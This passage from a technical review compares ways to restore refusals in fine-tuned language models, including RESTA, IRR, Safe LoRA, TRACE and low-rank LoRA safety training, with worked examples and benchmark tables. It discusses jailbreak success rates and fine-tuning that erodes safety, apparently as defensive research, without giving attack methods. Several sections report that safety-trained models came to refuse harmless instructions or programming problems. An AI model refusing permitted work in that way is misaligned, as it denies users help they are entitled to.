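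Suppose a model has only four weights. Fine-tuning changed them by (0.4, −0.3, 0.1, −0.2), and the safety vector is (0.2, 0.5, −0.1, −0.3). The lower rows show the task update that each method would leave, using Safe LoRA's exact projection and treating the safety vector as a single column.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task update | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
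| Safety vector | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Product of the two | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| After RESTA, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| After IRR, before adjustment | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| After Safe LoRA's projection | −0.010 | −0.026 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

RESTA changes all four weights, including the first and fourth, which fine-tuning had already moved in the safe direction. IRR marks the second and third entries because their products are negative. If refusals depend much more on the second weight than on the third, and $\rho$ is 50%, IRR removes only the second entry.

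The adjustment might then move the first weight a little. If the second column of $H^{-1}$ were (0.2, 1, 0, 0), the formula would give a movement of (0.06, 0.3, 0, 0). The task update would become (0.46, 0, 0.1, −0.2).

Before that adjustment, RESTA and IRR move the weights by almost the same total distance, 0.31 and 0.30, but IRR changes only the second weight. If the maths skill depends on the other three, only RESTA lowers maths performance. If it depends mostly on the second weight, IRR does slightly more harm than RESTA, which moves that weight by only 0.25. IRR therefore has an advantage only if the weights that matter most for refusals differ from those that matter most for maths.

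Projection removes about 94% of the task update's length, because the update is nearly at right angles to the safety vector. Projection keeps movement along that vector in either direction, and the small remainder points away from safety. This is a problem for the theory behind Safe LoRA. If fine-tuning damaged safety by moving the weights backwards along the safety vector, as Bhardwaj and colleagues assume, exact projection would preserve the damage and discard the rest of the update.

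### How the three methods compare on maths and code

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on two copies of Llama-2-7B-chat, one fully fine-tuned on GSM8K and the other on CodeAlpaca-20k, a collection of programming instructions. They used the same safety vector for RESTA and Safe LoRA. A moderation model judged the answers to three sets of harmful requests and to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past refusals. The table gives percentages, and a higher share of safe answers is better.

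| Maths | GSM8K | Safe answers, harmful requests | Safe answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 43.06 | 80.12 | 35.25 |
| Safe LoRA | 22.61 | 99.91 | 82.93 |
| RESTA | 41.93 | 99.26 | 76.98 |
| IRR | 42.91 | 99.56 | 79.65 |

| Code | HumanEval | Safe answers, harmful requests | Safe answers, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 19.02 | 69.99 | 27.44 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.89 | 99.85 | 79.35 |
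| RESTA | 14.88 | 98.76 | 78.60 |
| IRR | 18.96 | 98.96 | 81.12 |

All three methods made the models nearly as safe as the aligned model, which gave safe answers to 99.95% of the harmful requests and 82.96% of the jailbreaks. But Safe LoRA lowered the GSM8K score by almost half, while IRR lowered it by 0.15 points.

Wu and colleagues' results table doesn't include the aligned model's maths and code scores, but Bhardwaj and colleagues measured them at 22.74 on GSM8K and 11.59 on HumanEval. Using those scores as the baseline, IRR kept about 99% of the gain from fine-tuning on both tasks. RESTA kept 94% of the maths gain and 44% of the code gain. Safe LoRA kept 4% of the code gain and none of the maths gain, where it scored slightly below the aligned model (−1%). These shares are approximate because the two groups' set-ups differed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' own fully fine-tuned maths model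 scored only 31.39. The code gain is also small, about 12 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

Comparing the methods at a single setting each could be misleading if one method had a better setting. Wu and colleagues chose a different $\rho$ for each task, 60% for maths and 10% for code. They also varied the strength of RESTA and IRR and plotted performance against safety. As the model became safer, RESTA's performance held up at first and then declined, especially on code. IRR performed better than RESTA at safety levels close to the aligned model's.

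They then removed parts of IRR to find out which ones mattered. Choosing the entries at random, or ranking them by Fisher information without first checking the signs, usually reduced performance much more for the same improvement in safety. Leaving out the final adjustment made only a small difference. IRR's advantage therefore comes mostly from choosing which entries to remove, as this view predicts.

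Using DARE alone to drop entries at random left the GSM8K score at 42.99 and safe answers at 80.20%. Much of the task update was evidently redundant, since the model could lose a random part of it without losing maths ability. This helps explain how IRR could remove 60% of the conflicting entries with so little loss of performance. The DARE result also shows that removing entries restores safety only if the right ones are removed.

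### Why projection can erase the maths gain

Safe LoRA's scores of 22.61 and 11.89 are almost exactly those of the aligned model before fine-tuning on maths or code. Its safety scores are also close to the aligned model's. The projection seems to have undone most of the fine-tuning, including both the loss of safety and the gains in maths and code.

The shortcut formula suggests how this could happen. In an exact projection, every direction of the update either survives in full or disappears. If the columns of a square $V$ are all independent, they span the whole space and $\hat{C}$ changes nothing. The shortcut behaves differently. It multiplies the update's component along each direction by

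$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the aligned and unaligned models differ along direction $i$. Suppose a layer has two directions, with $\sigma$ values of 0.2 and 0.02. The length of $V$ is then about 0.201, and the two factors are 0.199 and 0.002. The exact projection would leave this layer's update untouched, but the shortcut removes 80% of it in one direction and 99.8% in the other. An update that shrinks almost to zero leaves the layer close to its aligned state, which restores the refusals and removes the skill.

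The threshold doesn't prevent this. A cosine compares the directions of two matrices and ignores their lengths, so halving $V$ would select the same layers but leave their updates half as large. The choice of unaligned model therefore matters. Wu and colleagues used a copy made by fine-tuning, which is probably much closer to the aligned model than the base model is. That would make $V$ smaller and shrink the updates more. Hsu and colleagues compared the two choices and found almost identical harmfulness scores, but that comparison didn't cover task performance.

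Their own experiment with full fine-tuning fits the same explanation. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat entirely on harmful examples, which lowered its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, from 6.31 to 4.33. Safe LoRA raised the score to 6.40 and returned the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse to 3.03%, the same as the aligned model's. Since the training had taught the model nothing useful, simply returning to the aligned model would have looked like complete success.

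### Whether the comparison was fair to Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues designed Safe LoRA for LoRA updates, but Wu and colleagues tested it on full fine-tuning and don't state the threshold they used. Safe LoRA's losses depend heavily on that threshold, which determines how many layers are projected. Hsu and colleagues found that projecting more layers harms performance more.

With a carefully chosen threshold, the losses in their own experiments were much smaller. They fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA to summarise dialogues, with 100 harmful examples mixed into the training data. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary. The last two columns show the percentage of harmful requests the model answered without a recognisable refusal phrase.

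| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Restored | Share of gain kept | Not refused, fine-tuned | Not refused, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.00 | 50.66 | 49.79 | 95% | 45.45 | 8.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.66 | 49.37 | 49.04 | 98% | 20.61 | 10.30 |
| Gemma | 32.38 | 49.95 | 46.49 | 80% | 93.33 | 32.42 |

For Llama-2, a threshold of 0.35 selected seven layers, about 11% of those with LoRA updates. Llama-3 needed about 35%. Google's open model Gemma lost more of its gain from fine-tuning and remained much less safe. A version of Llama-2 trained without harmful examples kept its summarising skill after the same edit, and its score rose from 49.57 to 50.96.

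These results show that Safe LoRA doesn't always erase a skill, but they don't show that it preserves maths performance. A summary can match slightly fewer words in the reference and still be useful, but one wrong step usually makes a maths answer wrong. Hsu and colleagues didn't test Safe LoRA on GSM8K or HumanEval.

Yi, Zheng and colleagues tested maths with LoRA in *NLSR* (2025). They fine-tuned an aligned version of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 GSM8K examples, 5% of which they replaced with harmful ones, and then applied Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.6. Accuracy fell from 51.0 to 27.2, a drop similar to the one Wu and colleagues found after full fine-tuning, while the harmful score fell only from 53.2 to 45.0. On a sentiment test, the same threshold lowered accuracy by less than a point. The maths result shows that using LoRA doesn't guarantee that a large loss will be avoided, although a threshold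 of 0.6 is much stricter than the 0.35 that worked well for summaries.

In a later comparison, maths performance instead rose by about 8.9 points on GSM8K after Safe LoRA. Wu and colleagues' figure of 22.61 is therefore best read as the loss from one strong projection, not as a fixed property of the method.

### Replacing only the damaged neurons

NLSR, short for "neuron-level safety realignment", makes smaller edits than Safe LoRA. Yi and colleagues argue that correcting a whole layer also changes neurons that the task needs. They first build a reference model that is safer than the aligned one. If $W_0$ are the LoRA weights after basic safety training and $W_a$ those after further training on preferences between answers, the reference weights are

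$$W_e = (1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0$$

This continues in the direction that the further training had already taken, by an additional fraction $\beta$.

Next, they identify the parts of the LoRA weights that matter most for producing safe answers, by default the top 20%. They compare these parts in the fine-tuned model with the same parts in the reference model. In the layers where the two differ most, they copy the reference values into the fine-tuned model. The remaining weights stay as they were.

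On GSM8K, this brought the harmful score down to 15.4, while accuracy rose from 51.0 to 55.6. The rise is hard to interpret without the aligned model's score before fine-tuning, but there was no sign of a maths loss. On AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, the harmful score fell from 55.7 to 19.7 and accuracy fell from 88.8 to 87.8.

### Merging layers and learning a better vector

RESTA, Safe LoRA and IRR date from the Llama-2 period, but researchers have continued to develop the same ideas. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges the fine-tuned model with a separate model trained for safety, but only in the layers where safety has deteriorated. On four language models, it reports a better balance between safety and task performance than other defences. The safety-trained model requires some extra training, though a developer can reuse it for several tasks.

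*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes an even narrower edit. Earlier researchers had found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal, and had made models stop refusing by removing that direction from the weights. The new method instead takes the refusal direction from the aligned model and writes it into some of the fine-tuned model's weight matrices. It is meant to leave harmless answers unchanged.

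Another approach is to improve the vector itself. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train a low-rank safety patch in advance, then add it to any model fine-tuned from the same aligned version. They repeatedly simulate fine-tuning that weakens refusals, hold the resulting weights fixed, and train the patch to restore refusals while preserving answers to harmless requests. The patch therefore has to work for many degrees of damage. The patch needs training, but the fine-tuned model needs no further training.

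Li and colleagues tested it on fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. Across dialogue summaries, database queries and GSM8K, performance stayed within 1.7 points of the fine-tuned model's. At least 94% of answers to harmful requests were safe.

Older methods did much worse in the same tests. When Li and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the GSM8K training data, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 40% on maths, and 12% of its answers were safe. RESTA raised the share of safe answers to 21%. SafeDelta, a projection method from 2025, raised it to 98% but reduced the maths score to 2%. Safe LoRA had a similar effect on summaries, reducing the score from 47% to 8%. Li and colleagues suggest that SafeDelta suppresses more of the update when the update is larger, and so removes the task skill along with the damage.

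One of their experiments nearly isolates the effect of the vector. They applied RESTA at various strengths to two Llama models, one trained on harmful data and one on harmless summaries. At a strength that made 74.4% of the harmful model's answers safe, the summary model's score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. When they added their own patch in the same way instead of RESTA's vector, 97.8% of the harmful model's answers were safe and the summary model scored 46.3%. So most of RESTA's loss in this test came from the contents of its vector, and adding a vector to the weights need not destroy a skill.

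RESTA lowered performance much less in Wu and colleagues' maths test, by only 1.13 points. The model in that test had been trained on harmless data, so it needed a smaller correction than a model trained on harmful data would. Performance falls quickly as the correction gets stronger, and RESTA cannot distinguish the parts of a stronger correction that harm the task from those that don't.

Fine-tuning also damages safety by different amounts, which makes it hard to choose one edit strength for every model. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) built a software library that tests many restoration methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on several subjects, then added a safety vector pointing from the released model towards a version with extra safety training. The aligned model had refused 80.3% of harmful requests on average across seven tests.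 After the edit, the maths-tuned model refused 96.7%, while the code-tuned model, which fine-tuning had damaged much more, refused only 71.1%.

A model that refuses more often than the aligned model may also refuse more harmless requests. This could be true of Li and colleagues' patch, which produced 100% safe answers in many tests. The patched model's good task scores show that it didn't start refusing maths problems or summaries, but Li and colleagues left the finer boundary between harmful and harmless requests to future work.

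Seth and colleagues also point out that more precise edits depend more on finding the right place to edit. They cite evidence against the idea that safety and capability occupy separate parts of the weights. If the two overlap everywhere, even a perfect search would find no edit that restores safety without reducing capability. The small losses with IRR and TRACE suggest that the overlap is often slight for arithmetic problems in models of seven to nine billion parameters. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their methods on AIME, where solutions take more steps and small errors can accumulate further.

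## The view that the cost comes from changing too many directions at once

Direct edits limit the damage by choosing which weights to change. Another approach is to train the model on refusals as usual, but limit the number of directions in which each layer can change. On this view, refusing requires changes in very few directions, but ordinary training changes the weights in dozens, and the unnecessary changes harm maths and code performance. If that is right, LoRA at a very low rank should restore safety with almost no loss in either.

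The smallest LoRA update has rank 1. It consists of a column $b$ and a row $a$, and it changes a layer's output for an input $x$ from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

Here $b$ includes LoRA's scaling constant, and $a \cdot x$ measures how far the input $x$ points along $a$. If training finds an $a$ for which $a \cdot x$ is large on harmful requests and close to zero on algebra problems, the layer handles algebra almost exactly as before. An update of rank 50 adds 50 such terms, and any of them might also change how the layer handles algebra.

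Earlier researchers had found a refusal direction in models' internal activity, which was already one reason to think that refusals need few directions. Springer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which pruning a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while pruning a random 3% had almost no effect.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, first measured how many directions full fine-tuning changes. They used the stable rank, which counts directions but gives less weight to those with little movement:

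$$\mathrm{intdim}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change $M$ along one direction, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. If three directions all have strength 3, the stable rank is 3. If the strengths are 3, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1.02. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained every weight of a 14B reasoning model on refusals, the stable rank of the change was about 40 to 100 in most layers.

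They then compared this kind of training with LoRA on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The training data was DirectRefusal, the set of short refusals that had so badly reduced s1.1-32B's reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data and LoRA for ten. LoRA had rank 1 and changed only the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

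After each pass, they measured safety on StrongReject and BeaverTails, and reasoning on AIME 2024, GPQA and stricter versions of the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. For the reasoning tests, they averaged results over eight sampled answers per question, which reduces the noise from AIME having only 30 questions.

Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the originals. The 7B model improved across the tests. The 14B model still did slightly worse on AIME and both programming tests, and the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME. Xue and Mirzasoleiman present these results as graphs without exact scores, so it is hard to say how small the losses were.

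This evidence doesn't fully support their title. They used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA often needs a higher rate, so this one could be reasonable for LoRA but too high for full fine-tuning. In that case, some of LoRA's advantage would come from the poor choice of learning rate for full fine-tuning, not from LoRA's low rank.

Some of the loss on code may also have come from over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming problems. Those models may still have been able to solve the problems. Over-refusal can also occur with LoRA, since Lee and colleagues' largest Qwen model refused over a third of harmless test prompts after LoRA training on the same refusals.

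### Where the low-rank update should go

Xue and Mirzasoleiman next varied the LoRA set-up on the 14B model and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each version reached over ten passes. Rank 1 gave the best combinations on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA, so higher ranks brought little or no benefit.

This comparison changed LoRA's scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, as well as the rank. Because $\alpha$ stayed at 16, the factor was 16 at rank 1 but only 4 at rank 4. Comparing many checkpoints reduces this problem, because a weaker update can catch up over more passes, but it doesn't remove it.

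Adding LoRA to the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference. The choice of matrix within the MLP blocks mattered more. Each MLP block has an up-projection that expands a token's representation, a gate that controls which of the expanded entries pass through, and a down-projection that shrinks the result back. Changing only the up-projection often worked as well as changing all three, and worked better on both programming tests. Changing only the gate or only the down-projection worked less well.

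Xue and Mirzasoleiman also restricted the up-projection updates to 16 of the model's 48 layers. Updating layers 17 to 32 did as well as updating all 48 on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on the programming tests. Updating earlier or later blocks of 16 layers gave clearly worse results. Earlier researchers had also found the clearest refusal directions in the middle layers. A developer might therefore restore most of the safety of a 14B model by changing 16 matrices along one direction each. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran these tests on a single model, and they don't know why the up-projection works best.

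### A theory of why a low rank could be enough

To explain these results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a simplified model in which one matrix $W$ has to perform two tasks. The base task stands for reasoning, and the second task stands for safety. Each input contains a signal, which lies in the task's own set of directions $\mathcal{V}$, and noise in all the other directions. The right answer depends only on the signal, through a target matrix $\Theta$. The average squared error is then

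$$L(W) = s^2\,\lVert P_{\mathcal{V}}(W - \Theta)\rVert_F^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert P_{\mathcal{V}^\perp} W\rVert_F^2$$

Here $s$ is the size of the signal and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. $P_{\mathcal{V}}$ keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the task's directions, and $P_{\mathcal{V}^\perp}$ keeps the rest. The first term is the error on the signal, and the second penalises any response to noise. A matrix of zeros, which outputs zero for every input, has a loss of $C$ on either task.

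Safety training starts from $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, which is perfect at the base task. Full fine-tuning eventually reaches $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$, the only matrix with no loss on the safety task. $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ responds to the noise in the safety inputs, and removing that response erases all of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$. The loss on the base task is then at least $C$, so the model is no better at reasoning than the matrix of zeros.

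LoRA can't make such a large change. Suppose the safety target has rank $r_{\text{ft}}$ and the developer chooses a LoRA rank $r$ at least that large. The difference, $\Delta = r - r_{\text{ft}}$, is the overshoot. The best update of rank $r$ uses $r_{\text{ft}}$ directions to learn the safety task. It then uses the spare ones to delete the $\Delta$ strongest directions of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, since this also reduces the response to noise. The loss on the base task is therefore at most about

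$$C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})}$$

The bound follows because no deleted direction can be stronger than the strongest one. Deleting a few directions removes only a small fraction of a skill that is spread over many.

Suppose $C = 1$ and the overshoot is 3. If the base skill has an intrinsic dimension of 15.5, the loss is at most about $3/15.5 = 0.19$, and at a dimension of 118.5 it is at most about 0.025. At 1.2 the formula gives 2.5, which is more than the loss from forgetting everything, so the bound doesn't limit the loss.

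Choosing too low a rank has the opposite problem, because the model can't learn the safety task. Its loss on that task is at least

$$C\left(1 - \frac{r}{\mathrm{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{ft}})}\right)$$

whenever this is positive. If safety had an intrinsic dimension of 10, a rank-1 update would leave at least 90% of the original loss.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated the model with a safety task of dimension 1.2 and base skills of the three dimensions above. With the simplest base skill, no rank gave a low loss on both tasks. At dimension 15.5 a narrow range of ranks achieved this, and at 118.5 a wide range did. The theory therefore supports using LoRA when the safety task is simple and the base skill is complex. They argue that reasoning is plausibly complex in this sense, but they didn't measure its dimension.

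### What the theory leaves out

The theory depends on strong assumptions. The model is a single linear layer that starts out perfect at the base task, and each task's noise is much weaker than the other task's signal. The most important assumption is that the two tasks' signals lie in orthogonal directions. Critics of the low-rank view doubt that safety and reasoning are separate, so the theory assumes much of what is in dispute.

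The result about full fine-tuning also describes training that has run to the end. Suppose the safety signal has size 1, the noise 0.1 and the training step 0.25. In the equations, each step halves the remaining safety error but shrinks what is left of the base matrix by only 0.5%. After ten steps, only 0.1% of the safety error remains, while the base matrix keeps 95% of its original strength. The loss on the base task is then about 0.002$C$. Removing 90% of the base matrix would take about 460 steps.

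In this model, a developer could avoid most of the forgetting by stopping training early. Real networks are evidently harder to protect, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested their fully fine-tuned models after every pass and still found a trade-off. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why full fine-tuning did badly.

This view doesn't explain LoRA's remaining losses either. If restoring safety requires changing at least one direction, a rank-1 update changes no more than necessary, so the view predicts almost no loss of reasoning at rank 1. But the 14B model still lost some accuracy on AIME and code.

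### The same comparison on instruction-tuned models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested LoRA on ordinary instruction-tuned models, which don't write long chains of thought. They used two training methods, with about 4,000 jailbreaks paired with safe answers. In refusal training, the model learns to imitate the safe answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a safe answer more likely relative to an unsafe answer to the same request.

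They ran full fine-tuning on the safety data alone and on a mixture of that data with 12,000 general examples. They trained with LoRA only on the safety data. The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, followed by scores on MATH500 and HumanEval.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks | MATH500 | HumanEval | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
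| None | 40.05 | 71.2 | 80.9 | 18.30 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| Refusals, full | 0.05 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 0.05 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| Refusals and general data, full | 16.25 | 61.4 | 79.9 | 15.30 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| Refusals, LoRA | 7.80 | 70.2 | 81.2 | 0.45 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| DPO, full | 15.95 | 66.4 | 80.6 | 6.45 | 45.8 | 67.4 |
| DPO and general data, full | 29.95 | 69.2 | 82.6 | 21.15 | 47.4 | 64.5 |
| DPO, LoRA | 29.40 | 71.6 | 81.5 | 11.15 | 46.2 | 67.8 |

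The table shows how additional safety training affects skills that the released models already had. These models were already aligned, and nobody had fine-tuned them for maths or code, so they had no gains from fine-tuning to lose.

Refusal training with LoRA lowered Qwen's MATH500 score by one point, compared with nearly 11 for full fine-tuning. More attacks also succeeded after LoRA, so weaker safety training could explain part of the difference. The Llama results are harder to explain that way, because both methods stopped almost every attack, yet full fine-tuning lowered the maths score by 13.2 points and LoRA by 0.2.

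The runs with general data are even better evidence for LoRA. On both models, LoRA refusal training stopped more attacks than full refusal training on the mixture, and it preserved more maths performance. If LoRA's only advantage were that it changed the models less, the LoRA-trained models should have been less safe.

Learning rates can't easily explain these results. Mou and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-5}$ for LoRA and $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning, because high rates tend to cause severe forgetting in full fine-tuning, while low rates make LoRA learn slowly. Their rate for full fine-tuning was 50 times lower than Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, but full refusal training still damaged maths performance.

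The DPO results are less favourable to LoRA, which preserved maths but stopped fewer attacks than full fine-tuning on the same safety data. Full DPO left Llama's maths score unchanged at 45.8 while cutting successful attacks by almost two thirds, so an update that can use every direction in a layer doesn't always harm maths.

Full DPO did cause a different failure. Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 11.8, well below the 25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Forgetting alone shouldn't push a model below chance. The test counted an answer only if it began with the correct letter, and Mou and colleagues found that the models trained only on safety data often refused harmless instructions. Refusals or wrongly formatted answers therefore probably caused much of the drop.

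Results on two other models were similar. Full refusal training lowered the MATH500 score from 10.0 to 0.4 on Mistral-7B and from 74.8 to 59.4 on Qwen2.5-14B. With LoRA instead, the scores were 12.6 and 71.0. The 14B model's HumanEval score fell by nearly ten points with full training and by less than one with LoRA.

LoRA's losses also stayed small when Mou and colleagues added new types of jailbreak over three rounds of training. By the end, the attack success rate on Llama had fallen from 18.3% to 1.5%, and its MATH500 score had returned to 45.8. On Qwen, the attack success rate fell from 40.05% to 14.55%, and the MATH500 score dropped by one point.

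The two LoRA studies differ on rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough for a 14B model, whereas Mou and colleagues got their best results on Qwen2.5-14B with rank 16. When Mou and colleagues tested smaller models, very low ranks harmed general performance more, and very high ranks restored less safety. The theory predicts nearly the reverse, since a low rank should protect the skill and a high rank should make safety easier to learn. The jailbreak data may require more directions than refusing plain requests, but that wouldn't explain why higher ranks restored less safety.

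### A small model on which LoRA failed

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried LoRA on an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They measured its usefulness on three short language-understanding tests, COPA, MultiRC and CB, and its safety on StrongReject. This time LoRA did not give a good combination of usefulness and safety. They took this as support for their theory, because following instructions is presumably simpler than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension.

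That explanation doesn't fit Mou and colleagues' results very well. Their models were also instruction-tuned, and LoRA refusal training barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's score on the conversation test MT-Bench, from 7.65 to 7.64. The explanation could still be right if it applies to particular skills rather than types of model. Even in an instruction-tuned model, maths and open conversation might be spread over many directions, while a test like COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, might depend on only a few.

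Model size is another possible explanation. A 1.5B model has narrower layers than a 7B one, so its skills have fewer directions to spread across, and a rank-1 update may be more likely to disturb them. Training strength may also matter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's standard LoRA recipe used a learning rate five times higher than Mou and colleagues' and, at rank 1, multiplied the update by 16. Settings that suit a 14B reasoning model could be too strong for a much smaller one.

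The safety examples could also explain the difference. Mou and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 wrote for each jailbreak. These are probably closer to how an instruction-tuned model normally writes than DirectRefusal's single repeated thought is. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that a model loses more reasoning ability the more the safety data differs from its own text.

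Testing Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on both COPA and maths before and after LoRA safety training could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If only the COPA score fell, the complexity of the skill would be the likely cause. If both fell, model size, training strength or data would be more plausible.

### Whether LoRA's updates avoid the model's skills

LoRA's updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, although Mou and colleagues had expected LoRA to preserve performance by making smaller changes. They therefore proposed that an update's direction matters more than its size. An update should not interfere with the original matrix if it acts only on inputs for which that matrix produces little output.

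To test this, they took the eight input directions to which each original weight matrix responds most strongly, and the eight to which its update responds most strongly. If the columns of $V_0$ and $V_\Delta$ hold these directions, the entries of

$$V_\Delta^\top V_0$$

are the cosines between them. An entry of 0 means that two directions are orthogonal, and an entry of 1 or −1 means that they lie along the same line. They looked at the largest entry for each matrix. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

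LoRA's overlap of less than 0.1 shows that it mostly missed the eight strongest directions, but a random update would too. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such cosines would be about 0.04. The original matrix also responds to thousands of other directions, and maths may depend on some of them. The high overlap for full fine-tuning is more informative because it is far above chance.

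Their measurements of the models' internal activity are more direct. They ran harmless instructions and jailbreaks through each model and recorded how far its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, had moved from those of the original model. LoRA refusal training moved the hidden states less than full fine-tuning did when the prompts were harmless and more when they were jailbreaks, as a selective update should.

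Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA updates on code and finance examples for comparison. These updates overlapped more with the original weights and reduced general performance more than the safety update did. Safety may therefore be unusually easy to add without disturbing other skills, and LoRA may protect a model less well during other kinds of training.

### The argument that orthogonality does not last

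Even if a safety update starts out orthogonal to the directions that a skill needs, it may not stay that way. The argument about curvature that Springer and colleagues made for task training that damages refusals could apply here too. If $g$ is the gradient of the training loss at the start, then after a short time $t$ the weights have moved by about

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term is the initial direction of training. If it avoids the sensitive directions, training does no harm at first. The second term describes how the path bends because the gradient changes as the weights move, and this term can point directly at the sensitive directions.

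Suppose training needs to move one weight, $u$, while maths performance depends on another, $v$, and the safety loss is $-u - uv$. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient moves only $u$, so a developer who checked only the first step would see no threat to maths. Once $u$ has moved, the $-uv$ term starts to move $v$ as well. After time 0.1, $u$ is about 0.1 and $v$ is about 0.005. After time 0.2, $v$ is about 0.02.

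LoRA doesn't prevent this drift. It limits how many directions an update can use, but training still determines those directions, and they can change as training continues. Removing the sensitive part of the update once, at the beginning, wouldn't prevent the drift either. Springer and colleagues argue that a developer would have to keep tracking the sensitive directions throughout training.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the bending, which they call curvature coupling. Their theorem assumes that it exceeds some positive amount. Their experiments confirmed that refusals depend on a few sharply curved directions, but they did not measure the coupling, because the calculation required too much computing power. They also didn't study safety training that damages maths. The small losses in the LoRA experiments suggest that any drift in those runs did little harm.

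They scored how far each task update moved into the directions that matter for refusals. The score mostly distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. They suspect that LoRA adds strong new directions to the model, which makes comparing an update with the original model's directions less reliable. The low overlap that Mou and colleagues found could be less reliable for the same reason.

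### The argument that safety has no directions of its own

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether separate safety directions exist. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. To find candidate safety directions, they took the difference between each aligned model and its base model and ranked the directions in that difference by strength. They repeated this with models they had trained specifically on safe answers.

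Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate directions. This preserved more of the GSM8K gain after maths training, and more of the harmfulness after harmful training, than keeping random directions did. If the candidate directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have depended on them more than the maths update did. The researchers concluded instead that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model.

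In another test, they mixed harmful examples into the maths data, at 20% of the total, and removed the candidate directions from the resulting update. Both harmfulness and maths accuracy fell. Maths accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so for a developer this is worse than removing directions at random. This is another reason why projection methods such as Safe LoRA can erase a maths gain along with the damage to safety.

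The candidate directions might have been the wrong ones, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another. They measured the overlap between two sets of directions, held as the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, by

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions in the two sets. The result is 0 when the sets are orthogonal and 1 when they span the same space, or when one contains the other. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. But the harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the alignment update, although alignment and harmful training both change safety. In the models trained on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with maths than with harmful training.

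These results are strong evidence against the idea that a large region of the weights is used only for safety, but weaker evidence against using LoRA to restore safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested sets containing between 1% and 99% of a matrix's directions, whereas a rank-1 LoRA update uses only one direction. They also didn't train a model on refusals with LoRA and measure how much maths performance it lost.

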